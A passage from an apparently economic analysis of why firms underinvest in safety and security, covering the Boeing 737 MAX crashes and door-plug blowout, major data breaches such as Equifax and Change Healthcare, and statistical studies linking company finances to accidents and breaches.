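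The MAX should also have had an alert that told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on planes whose airlines had bought an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing blamed its supplier, but Boeing had tested the software in July 2015 and missed the fault. It noticed the fault in August 2017 and postponed the repair until 2020, when it planned to release another version of the plane. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 planes without a working alert. The FAA said its safety rules did not require the alert, but Boeing had to install a working one because it was part of the approved design.

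In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the 737 MAX programme's avionics regression testing, which checks that changes to the electronics have not broken something else, to lower costs. The cut amounted to roughly one person's work for a year on a programme costing billions of dollars. There is no evidence that those hours would have exposed the flaw in MCAS.

### The price of simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to qualify on the MAX through a computer course, without simulator training. Teal called this a "design objective". In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract promising Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and $391 million.

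The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have taken 7% to 8% of its profit on every plane sold to Southwest. By January 2020, the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. Simulator training would have been worthwhile for Boeing if it had reduced the chance of such a loss by one or two percentage points, counting only the discount and the cost of the crashes.

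That comparison somewhat overstates the case for training. Boeing might also have lost sales to Airbus, and its chief technical pilot for the 737 warned in 2015 that some airlines could not get enough simulators. And training would have helped only if it had taught pilots what to do when MCAS misfired. For society, though, the $1 million would have been a transfer from Boeing to Southwest. Society's costs would have been the simulators, the instructors and the days when pilots were not flying passengers.

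Boeing worked hard to avoid a requirement for simulator training. At a meeting in June 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as part of an older system called speed trim. According to the minutes, they worried that presenting it as something new could lead to "a greater certification and training impact." In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA provisionally agreed. The FAA estimated that pilots could complete the computer course in about two hours.

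In 2017 some foreign airlines asked for simulator training, although the regulator did not require it. Boeing's chief technical pilot persuaded at least one of them not to use it. That December he wrote, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$." In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

### The ten-second test

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot was flying a simulator when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic", because by then it was impossible to stop the plane from going too fast. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots about it, and Boeing replied that it did not have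 to.

The same documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds, so Boeing had some support for its assumption. But a typical time is a poor predictor of rare accidents because it leaves out the slowest crews. If one crew in 20 reacted too slowly (an invented figure), most simulator sessions would go well, but one malfunction in 20 would end in a crash.

The test also came before the redesign that made MCAS stronger, and the pilots who crashed faced many other confusing warnings. In December 2018 Boeing acknowledged to the FAA that, before certification, it had not used a simulator to test the combination of failures that could set off MCAS, or how all the resulting alarms would affect a crew.

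### Spending, error and concealment

Accounts of the MAX often run together three different failures: spending too little, making a wrong engineering assumption and withholding information.

| Decision | Main failure | Evidence that money mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Let MCAS rely on one sensor | Wrong assumption | Weak, because the second sensor was already there |
| Skip a new failure analysis after the 2016 redesign | Wrong assumption | Indirect, through schedule pressure |
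| Reject synthetic airspeed | Too little spending | Strong |
| Leave the disagreement alert broken | Withheld information and a postponed repair | Moderate |
| Avoid simulator training | Too little prevention, with some concealment | Strong |
| Keep the ten-second result inside Boeing | Withheld information | Indirect, through the training goal |

A bigger safety budget would have helped most with synthetic airspeed and training. It might not have corrected a mistake nobody had noticed, because that would have required someone independent to question the design.

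Boeing's wish to avoid training costs probably made the FAA less likely to catch the danger in MCAS. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. The panel thought that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood the system, they would probably have required an "issue paper", a formal study of an unusual feature, which would probably have identified the danger. The FAA produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS. So a financial motive may have contributed to the engineering error by reducing outside scrutiny, even if nobody refused to pay for a safer design.

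Boeing told the Committee in September 2020 that it "did not hide MCAS from the FAA". It said its employees had repeatedly described the system to regulators and customers as new, and had told the FAA about its extension to low speeds. There is some truth in this, since FAA staff observed the stronger version during test flights. But the official who allowed Boeing to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not know about the redesign, which Boeing's managers had approved only hours before the request. Four months after sending its letter, Boeing admitted in a deal with prosecutors that two employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. (A Texas jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.)

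The FAA's draft review from February 2019 found that Boeing had complied with its rules, although it questioned some assumptions about pilots. But by November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure". Compliance is a weak defence if the company does most of the checking, and it has little bearing on whether more prevention would have saved Boeing money.

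### Countdown clocks and the Renton factory

Managers of the MAX programme kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the first time the plane was powered up and to its first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called it an "excitement generator", but said it also reminded staff of the schedule. Careful projects have deadlines too, so the clock is weaker evidence of production pressure than the rewards Boeing gave. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule, and it gave its technical pilots an award for their work on the training course that needed no simulator. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would predict that rewarding speed and low training costs draws effort away from safety when safety is hard to measure.

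More direct evidence of production pressure comes from the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor there, emailed the 737's general manager about exhausting schedules and falling quality. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, and said he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. Pierson later testified that when the two met, he told the manager the military would stop production if it had such problems, and the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production, and Lion Air flight 610 crashed three months after the meeting.

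The Lion Air sensor came from a repair shop in Florida, and the flaw in MCAS was in the design, so both planes would have had that flaw even if Renton had built them perfectly. Pierson's warnings are better evidence of how Boeing's managers responded to bad news than of what caused the crashes.

### Did share buybacks crowd out safety?

The economist William Lazonick, whose research the Committee cites, calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019 and paid another $17.4 billion in dividends. Buybacks return money to investors and often raise the price of the remaining shares. Lazonick argued that this spending may have left too little money for testing and safety analysis.

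Boeing could have afforded to spend much more on safety. Its buybacks alone came to about six times the estimated $7 billion difference in cost between a new plane and a re-engined one, and about 110 times the most it could have owed Southwest.

Boeing's buybacks are unlikely to have crowded out safety in a literal sense, because a company with $43 billion to spare does not cut 2,000 hours of testing for lack of money. Boeing also chose to re-engine the 737 in 2011, before the period that Lazonick counted, and the danger of losing American Airlines to Airbus made time at least as important as cost. To show crowding out, researchers would need to find a safety request that managers turned down to protect the buyback budget, and the Committee doesn't cite one.

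A more plausible argument is that managers cared too much about the share price, which led to both the buybacks and the cost-cutting. Critics date this attitude to Boeing's 1997 merger with its rival McDonnell Douglas. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas to become Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm." Several current and former employees told the Committee that schedules and costs had gradually come to matter more than engineering. Their accounts fit short-termism, but people looking back after a disaster may remember the earlier years too fondly.

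Boeing's share price fits Stein's signal-jamming model poorly. In that model, investors expect hidden cuts and mark the shares down in advance. But Boeing's rose from $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash to $440 nine days before the Ethiopian one. Other news affects share prices too, but investors do not seem to have suspected how serious the problem was, even after the Lion Air crash had killed 189 people.

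### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet, six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. There were 177 people on board, and CBS News reported that eight had minor injuries.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, found that four bolts were missing. Boeing workers had removed the plug so that others could repair some rivets, and someone had put it back without the bolts. According to Michigan Public (2025), any one of the four could have prevented the accident, and investigators never found out who had reinstalled the plug. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* reports that only certain technicians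 should have opened or closed door plugs, and none of them was at work when someone closed this one. Nobody had filled in the paperwork for removing it either, so no inspector knew to check it.

The NTSB blamed the door plug accident on Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The accident was much closer to what Pierson had warned about than either crash had been. Preventing it would also have cost little, since it required only four bolts, a form and a trained person on the right shift. Funk (2025) reported in *NTSB Chair says systemic failures led to door plug flying off* that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the accident "never should have happened" if Boeing and the FAA had done enough.

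In its final report, the NTSB recommended that Boeing redesign the plug, refit planes already in service and keep better track of parts that workers remove (FLYING, *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*). The FAA told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it had "fundamentally changed" how it oversaw Boeing since the accident.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS. The same day, it filed an agreement to postpone the prosecution if Boeing met certain conditions. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the department said in May 2024, four months after the door-plug accident, that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Reed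 O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, did not approve the deal.

In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the case. In return, according to Fortune (2025), Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for victims' families, and safety and quality measures. Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025.

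Some of the families asked the appeals court to intervene, and it refused on 31 March 2026. Their lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court had rejected their challenge to the first agreement as premature in 2023 and was now rejecting it as too late. In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). The department can bring the charge back if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

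The charge was about deceiving a regulator. Underinvesting in safety is not in itself a crime, so the case gave Boeing more reason to be honest than to spend more on safety. The whole $1.1 billion is less than 6% of what the crashes had cost Boeing by early 2020.

Shareholders have not had much success in court either. They accused Boeing of putting profit before safety and exaggerating its commitment to safe aircraft before the door-plug accident, but an appeals court ruled in July 2026 that they could not sue as a class (Reuters, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, 2026). A Delaware court dismissed another suit, which tried to hold directors and officers responsible for the safety problems (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*). Victims' families can still win large sums. In August 2026 an Illinois jury awarded $29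 million to the family of a UN engineer who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

### What the crashes changed

The crashes led Boeing to change MCAS so that it uses both sensors and does not activate repeatedly. It is harder to tell whether the crashes changed how much Boeing spends on prevention in general, because the published agreements and accident findings do not include a yearly figure for it, and the $1.1 billion combines safety measures with fines and compensation.

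The door-plug accident suggests that Boeing did not apply the lesson of MCAS widely enough. By 2024 it had lost nearly $19 billion, and probably much more, because of one neglected risk, yet its factory still had no reliable way to detect that a panel was missing its bolts. Harm to outsiders is therefore a weak explanation for the neglect, since Boeing had already learned how much of the cost it would bear itself. Managers may have seen MCAS as a software problem they had fixed, and so failed to perceive the wider risk. A single accident can't show that Boeing had not improved at all, because mistakes can still happen in a better factory. However, the NTSB criticized Boeing's system, not just the work of one shift.

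Customers also had limited power to punish Boeing. *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate* (Corry, 2026) puts its backlog at 4,870 orders, more than eight years' work at 47 planes a month. An airline that cancels may have to wait a long time for a replacement.

The FAA put stronger pressure on Boeing after the door-plug accident by capping production at 38 MAX jets a month until the company could show consistent improvements in quality, as Particle News notes. Building 38 a month instead of 47 would cost Boeing about $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year at the profit margins that Moody's estimated before the crashes. Boeing could not have reached 47 straight away, so the true cost was probably lower. But the cap changed Boeing's incentive, because better quality control now led to permission to build more planes, a benefit that managers and investors could see.

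By June 2026 Boeing was making between 42 and 47 MAX jets a month, with a long-term target of 63. Judging by CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*, its chief executive has been cautious about raising the rate too soon, though he aims to reach 52 in 2027. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that the factory has taken longer than expected to settle at 47 because wing production has lagged. The slower growth could therefore be due to a shortage of wings as much as to greater care.

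Boeing is also opening another 737 production line. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the FAA must finish an audit before the line can deliver planes. In early December 2026, Boeing was days from delivering the first MAX 7, the smallest version (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest*). Pierson sent his warnings during an earlier increase in production, so the next few years will test Boeing's quality control better than the period when the FAA limited output.

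## Cybersecurity: breach investigations, surveys and measured costs

Criminals probe the computers of large companies every day, so a head of computer security sees many more failures than a refinery manager or an aircraft designer does, and researchers have many more firms to compare. Researchers also have investigators' accounts of several large breaches in which the company knew about a cheap protection but didn't have it in place.

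### Equifax and the unapplied patch

Equifax collects the credit histories of most American adults and sells reports on them to lenders. On 7 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, free software that ran parts of Equifax's website, released a patch for a serious flaw. Two days later Equifax's security staff told colleagues by email to install it within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on the site where people dispute mistakes in their credit reports. Intruders got in through that site in May and, over 76 days, took data on about 148 million people, including Social Security numbers.

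Equifax sent the email about the flaw to an out-of-date list, so it missed the people who maintained the site, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Actions Taken by Equifax and Federal Agencies in Response to the 2017 Breach* (2018). A network scan then failed to find the flaw. Equifax also had a device that checked network traffic for signs of an attack, but it could not read encrypted traffic without a valid digital certificate. According to the House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), staff spotted the intruders on the day they renewed this certificate, which had expired 19 months earlier.

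The patch was free, and a certificate costs a few hundred dollars at most. The main expense would have been keeping an accurate list of which machines ran which software, and paying people to test and install patches on all of them. Managers had reason to know this work was behind. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that a 2015 internal audit had found more than 8,500 overdue repairs, and that Equifax had never done a follow-up audit.

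By spring 2019 the breach had cost Equifax nearly $1.4 billion, about 40% of a year's revenue, though some of that paid for improvements it arguably needed anyway. A patching programme costing $10 million a year would have paid for itself if it had cut the yearly chance of such a loss by about 0.7 percentage points. Equifax was therefore probably investing too little for its own financial interests as well as for society's. But most of the people whose data it lost were not its customers and could not take their business elsewhere. In a settlement with regulators, Equifax agreed to provide up to $425 million for them, or less than $3 each.

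### Change Healthcare and the missing login check

Change Healthcare passes insurance claims and payments between US insurers, hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the country's largest health insurer, bought it in October 2022. In February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to log in to a remote-access server that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Nine days later they locked the company's systems and demanded a ransom.

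UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that company policy required a second login check on servers like this one. He said UnitedHealth had still been upgrading Change's older technology, but he could not explain why this server lacked the check. If the company's own account is right, it failed to make sure the policy was carried out after the merger, rather than deciding to leave the check out to save money.

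Adding the check to one server would have taken some staff time and a few extra seconds at each login. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and put the total cost of the attack in 2024 at about $3.1 billion. If securing every remote-access server at Change had cost $10 million (an invented figure), it would have been worthwhile if it lowered the probability of the attack by at least 1 in 310.

Still, $3.1 billion was less than 1% of UnitedHealth's revenue that year, and much of the harm fell on other people. The criminals took data on about 190 million people. Many hospitals and doctors could not submit claims for weeks and so were not paid. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial harm and 74% said the attack had affected patient care. The association lobbies for hospitals, and the hospitals wanted help from the government and UnitedHealth,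 so they had no reason to understate the damage. UnitedHealth lent providers billions of dollars interest-free, which covered some of the shortfall but did not make up for the disruption to patients.

### SK Telecom's three quiet years

In April 2025 SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, discovered that someone had stolen SIM card data belonging to almost all of its roughly 23 million customers. A team led by the Ministry of Science and ICT reported in July that 28 of the company's servers were infected, and traced the first infection to August 2021. SK Telecom had kept some server passwords in readable form. It had also not encrypted the secret keys that identify each SIM card to the network, although its two main rivals encrypted theirs.

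It had missed a good opportunity to find the intruders in February 2022, when staff discovered an infected server and cleaned it but checked only some of the records that might have shown how far the problem went. They also did not report it to the authorities, although the law required this.

The ministry also compared budgets, which investigators rarely do. SK Telecom spent about 3.8 billion won on security per million subscribers, compared with an average of 5.7 billion among Korean operators. Closing that gap would have cost around 45 billion won ($32 million) a year. In August 2025 the privacy regulator fined the company 134.8 billion won, about three times that annual amount. SK Telecom had already promised customers discounts and other benefits worth 500 billion won.

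A bigger budget might not have been enough. In 2025, government investigators discovered that KT, a rival that spent more on security, had found malware on dozens of its own servers in 2024 and had not disclosed it.

### What firms say about their budgets

Surveys also cover firms that have never had a serious breach. Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms*, asked senior executives in the United States what drove their security spending. Firms spent more if they treated security as an important part of their internal controls for financial reporting, the checks meant to keep a company's accounts reliable. They also spent more if they were concerned about a large loss or believed that security gave them a competitive advantage.

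Auditors examine financial controls, so security that counts as part of them is harder to cut unnoticed. Stein's signal-jamming model suggests that this would help. But the survey was taken at one time, so it cannot rule out that careful firms simply tend both to treat security as a financial control and to invest more in it.

Gordon and colleagues describe a strong tendency for private firms to underinvest in cybersecurity. In their review of the field, *The economics of cyber risk*, Abrardi, Comino and Grassini (2025) report that executives found the returns hard to quantify and often preferred to "wait and see". This shows how firms make the decision. To show that they spend too little, researchers would also need to estimate the losses that more spending would prevent.

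Figures on budgets have the same problem. Abrardi and colleagues cite work published in 2017 on Bank of Italy survey data, which found that the median Italian firm spent €4,530 a year on security, about 15% of a typical worker's gross wages. In a later analysis of the bank's data, nearly 90% of firms acknowledged that they might suffer an attack. Most Italian firms are small, and a small firm with little worth stealing may need only antivirus software and a backup, so low spending does not necessarily mean that firms ignored a danger they knew about.

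Larger organisations spend far more. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which has no security products to sell, surveyed 1,350 organisations in industries such as energy, banking and health for a report published in 2024. The median organisation spent €1.4 million on information security, twice as much as a year earlier, and security accounted for 9% of the technology budget. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) mentions another survey in which 88% of participants said their budgets had grown, and treats this as evidence against underinvestment. The evidence is weak because a budget can grow every year but more slowly than the threat.

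Managers' attitudes may be changing too. Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the United States for *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* and found growing recognition that good security can win business. If customers do reward it, firms have a selfish reason to protect other people's data. But managers who say in a survey that security matters may not spend more on it.

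### Whether basic precautions work

Firms would be right to spend little on security if it achieved little. Its effect is hard to measure because firms often buy protection after an attack, and those that expect attacks buy more of it. Simply comparing attacks on firms with more and less protection can therefore make precautions look harmful.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to get around this with a 2020–2021 Israeli government survey. The government required 2,500 businesses with more than ten employees to answer, and 2,020 did. The survey excluded agriculture, finance, education and health. Firms reported which of 20 precautions they used and whether they had had to handle an attack in the past 12 months. Six of the precautions were basic: strong passwords, prompt updates, a second login check, malware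 protection, encryption, and software that the manufacturer still supported. Only 37% of the firms in the analysis had all six.

As expected, firms with more precautions reported more incidents. So Gandal and colleagues used a piece of government security guidance from 2017 as an instrument, meaning something that changes how many precautions a firm takes but should not affect attacks in any other way. They compared firms that said they had fully followed the guidance with firms that knew about it but had followed it partly or not at all, for a total of 993 firms.

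In the raw figures, 42% of firms that had fully followed the guidance reported an incident, against 49% of the others. After adjusting for size and other characteristics, firms that had followed the guidance were about 15 percentage points more likely to have all six precautions. If those extra precautions explain the whole seven-point gap in incidents, having all six lowers a firm's risk by roughly 7/15, or 47 percentage points. With the full set of adjustments, the estimate was 38 points. For the riskiest firms, large ones with online sales and cloud services, that would reduce the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

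The estimated effect is large but imprecise. Its standard error is 22 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5.

The method also works only if the guidance affects incidents solely through the six precautions. Gandal and colleagues think of a firm that followed the guidance as "vigilant", and a vigilant firm may also train its staff better or keep less sensitive data online. The calculation would wrongly attribute the benefits of those habits to the precautions. But some firms may have followed the guidance because of an earlier attack, which would make the precautions look less effective than they are. Gandal and colleagues consider this second bias more likely and call their estimate conservative.

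Incidents in the survey included failed attempts that staff had to deal with, and only about one in ten firms that handled an incident reported any harm. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that basic precautions reduce incidents, but it does not show how much money they save.

### Executives' pay and security

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of managerial myopia on cybersecurity*, looked directly for short-termism in US firms from 2005 to 2017. They identified firms that had made unusually large cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can reduce quickly to raise this year's profit. These firms were more likely to suffer a data breach. The link came mainly from firms that seemed to be cutting to meet a short-term profit target.

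The link was also stronger where executives had more short-term incentives tied to the share price, and where share prices reacted more strongly to reported profits. Stein's model predicts both. Large institutional shareholders seemed to weaken it, since it was stronger in firms where they held little of the stock. Zhang Liandong, one of the researchers, told Chong in *Interim dollar gains, cybersecurity pains* that longer vesting periods for stock options, or bonuses that depend partly on security, could reduce the temptation.

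This is some of the best evidence for short-termism in computer security, but Chen and colleagues did not measure security spending. Discretionary spending includes much besides security, and a firm in trouble might cut all of it while also running old, vulnerable systems. A stronger test would track the security budget as executives became free to sell their shares on dates fixed years earlier, since those dates would not depend on the firm's current condition.

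Studies of executive pay are also hard to interpret because a breach can change what executives earn. UCCS's *How repeat data breaches inform executive compensation* describes research on 1,484 examples of executive pay, which found that after repeated breaches, firms gave executives other than the chief executive more incentive pay, apparently to encourage them to improve security. A researcher who compared firms at a single point in time might conclude that incentive pay had caused the breaches.

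An executive's rank may matter as well as their pay. In *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, Kwon, Ulmer and Wang found that firms with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to have breaches between 2003 and 2008. Again, this may be because firms that take security seriously are more likely to promote IT executives to that team.

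Warwick Business School reported that breached firms were no more likely to fire their chief executives, and that these executives were more likely to get a pay rise in the following years. If so, chief executives could neglect security with little risk to themselves, even when a breach cost the company a lot of money.

### What a breach costs the firm

There is a good case that many firms are not underspending by their own lights. Romanosky (2016), in *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents*, drew on a database of about 12,000 incidents, with cost figures for a minority of them. A typical incident cost the firm less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. That was roughly what such a firm spent on IT security in a year. (*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* gives these numbers as security spending alone, which makes them look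 like evidence of tight budgets instead of cheap breaches.)

A few enormous losses can make up most of the total cost, however, so the typical cost is the wrong figure for deciding how much to spend. *A New Approach to Quantifying, Reducing and Insuring Cyber Risk* (Gandal, Riordan and Bublil, 2020) cites a study that put the average loss at €36.8 million per incident. That average probably overrepresents incidents large enough to become public.

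The estimated value of the precautions depends heavily on which of these figures is used. Suppose the six precautions cut the yearly chance of an incident at one of the riskiest Israeli firms by 38 percentage points, and one incident in ten does harm. The yearly chance of a harmful incident would then fall by 3.8 percentage points. At $200,000 per harmful incident, that is worth $7,600 a year, which might not cover the staff time. At €36.8 million, it is worth about €1.4 million a year. A manager who has only seen ordinary incidents could easily use the smaller figure.

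For listed companies, researchers can also use event studies, which compare a company's share price return around the day of the news with the return expected from movements in the wider market. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) found an average shortfall of about 0.89% after a cyber incident, and no evidence that ransomware significantly affected a firm's value. For a company worth $10 billion, 0.89% is $89 million, far more than Romanosky's typical cost.

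The loss matters more if it lasts. Warwick Business School found that the shock was over in a few days, but that breached firms paid lower dividends and spent less on research for up to five years. Abrardi and colleagues describe conflicting results. One study found no significant effect on company performance over the following year, while another found that the damage to the share price could last three years. Breached firms also faced higher interest rates and stricter loan terms, so lenders may react to a breach for longer than shareholders do.

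The evidence on how customers react to breaches is just as mixed. In one survey of about 2,600 people that Abrardi and colleagues cite, only 11% had stopped dealing with a company after a breach. But sales records from a US department store showed that affected customers spent 30% less.

Event studies can also understate the cost, because they measure only what investors learn from the news. If investors already expected a company to have breaches, its share price was lower before the news. *Disentangling the sources of cyber risk premia* (2024) reviews evidence that investors demand higher returns from firms more exposed to cyber risk. That would make it more expensive for these firms to raise money, and give them some reason to improve their security if investors could see the improvement.

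### Why cheap breaches point to an externality

Short-termism can explain low security spending only where spending more would pay off in the long run. If a breach costs a firm 0.4% of its revenue and the share price recovers within a week, a patient owner would have little more reason to spend on security than an impatient one. The people whose data the firm loses may still face years of fraud, so an externality explains low spending at most firms better than short-termism does, unless the rare large losses are big enough to justify the firm spending more.

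The spread of malware is a second externality, because an organisation that delays a security update risks other people's computers as well as its own. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware reached more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries within a day, according to Gandal, Riordan and Bublil, although Microsoft had already released a patch.

Some evidence suggests that firms take more care when the law or the public holds them to account. Abrardi and colleagues cite a comparison of US states, which passed laws at different times requiring firms to tell people when their data was breached. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%, though part of the reduction may have come from people protecting themselves after being warned rather than from better security.

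*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) used job advertisements to study how firms responded to a breach, and found that they recruited more security staff, but also more lawyers and public relations staff. Public scrutiny made firms more likely to invest in security, as we would expect if some would otherwise have dealt only with the damage to their reputation.

The size of the shortfall is much less clear. *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium* (Baksy and Caratelli, 2026) models an economy in which attackers choose their targets and successful attacks reduce productivity across the whole economy. The subsidy that maximised output in this model led firms to invest almost 11% more in security. That gap is modest, but the model measures only lost output and would miss much of the harm to victims of the Equifax breach. Some security spending may even be higher than is best for society,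 because a firm can protect itself by making a rival the easier target.

Externalities do not explain all of the underinvestment. Equifax's breach cost the company itself 40% of a year's revenue, and Abrardi and colleagues report that firms are more likely to invest in prevention after they have suffered an attack. Chen and colleagues found that firms seemed to raise discretionary spending after breaches at others in their industry. A competitor's breach does not make a firm liable for more of the harm that its own breach would cause, so these firms may have underestimated the danger beforehand. They might also have had good reason to think that the same attackers would target them next.

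### AI and the cost of patching in 2026

AI tools have made it much cheaper to find flaws in software. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. In April, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, released a version that fixed 271 flaws found by a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic sells these models and benefits from the publicity, but Mozilla had to confirm and repair the flaws itself.

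Once a flaw is found, every organisation that uses the software still has to test and install the fix. As an invented example, suppose a company spends 2,000 staff hours a year on 100 urgent patches, or 20 hours on each. If the number of patches triples and automation halves the time each one takes, the company will need 3,000 hours. Browsers are an easy case because most update themselves. A hospital with old equipment that it cannot easily switch off may face a much steeper increase.

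Delay is also becoming more dangerous because attackers can use similar tools to work out what a new patch repairs. Attackers breached Equifax about two months after the patch came out, and a company with a similar backlog today would probably have less time.

The extra work may not last. Mozilla's engineers argue that a program contains a finite number of flaws, so defenders could eventually find nearly all of them. That is more plausible for a browser with a large team than for software that nobody maintains.

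### What a quiet year means

Frequent attacks should make it easier for a firm to learn whether its security works. Gandal and colleagues estimate that one of the riskiest Israeli firms has a 58% chance of a year without an incident if it takes all six precautions, and a 20% chance if it does not. One quiet year therefore raises the odds that such a firm takes all six precautions by a factor of 2.9. For the two refineries with yearly risks of 1% and 2%, ten quiet years raised the odds that a refinery was the safer one by a factor of only 1.11.

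But this assumes that firms notice the attacks. Suppose the careful firm detects every incident and the careless one detects only a quarter of them. The careless firm now has an 80% chance of a year that looks quiet, against 58% for the careful firm, so a clean record makes it more likely that a firm is careless. SK Telecom had more than three years that looked quiet because it missed an intrusion. Its staff found an infected server in 2022, but that did not lead them to the rest.

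Unlike corrosion in a refinery pipe, attackers also respond to what defenders do. In Baksy and Caratelli's model, criminals mostly avoid the smallest firms, which have little to steal, and the largest, which are well protected, so medium-sized firms suffer most. A firm can therefore become a target because it has grown or because others have improved their defences, even if its own security has not worsened.

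## Statistical studies of company finances and accidents

Investigators went to Texas City and Macondo because disasters had happened there, so their records can't be used to estimate how many firms cut prevention just as deeply and had no accident. Hindsight makes this problem worse, because after an explosion, an email that predicted it stands out from emails that predicted accidents that never happened.

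Investigators who visit only plants that exploded can't tell whether budget cuts are linked to explosions. Suppose they visit 20 such plants and find that 15 had made deep cuts. If three-quarters of the plants that didn't explode had made the same cuts, plants that made deep cuts were no more likely to explode than the others. If only a quarter had, plants that made deep cuts were about nine times as likely to explode.

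Statistical studies include firms that were lucky enough to avoid accidents, and they apply the same measure to every firm. But researchers can't read thousands of companies' emails, and few companies publish what they spend on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, note that companies generally don't even track this spending. Most researchers therefore compare firms' finances with their accidents and infer how the finances affected prevention.

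### Airlines after a bad year

Airlines suit this method because even privately owned US carriers have to disclose their finances, and serious accidents are hard to hide. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She defined an accident as an event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged the aircraft. The average airline had 1.3 accidents a year and a fatal one about every six years.

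In Rose's model, the number of accidents to expect at an airline in a given year is

*D* × exp(*b* × *m* + other factors)

where *D* is the number of flights and *m* is the airline's operating margin, its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. Rose used the previous year's margin, because an accident can itself reduce profits. The other factors included the average length of the flights, the share that went abroad, whether the airline was based in Alaska, and the general improvement in safety over time.

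Rose estimated *b* at −0.97. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At early-1980s accident rates, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about a 15% decrease in accidents to a slight increase.

Good managers might both earn higher profits and run safer airlines, in which case the profits themselves would not affect safety. Rose tested this by comparing each airline with its own long-run average, and the link between low profits and accidents became stronger. Airlines tended to have more accidents after their less profitable years, which permanent differences in management quality can't explain. However, a new and incompetent management could still have damaged both profits and safety.

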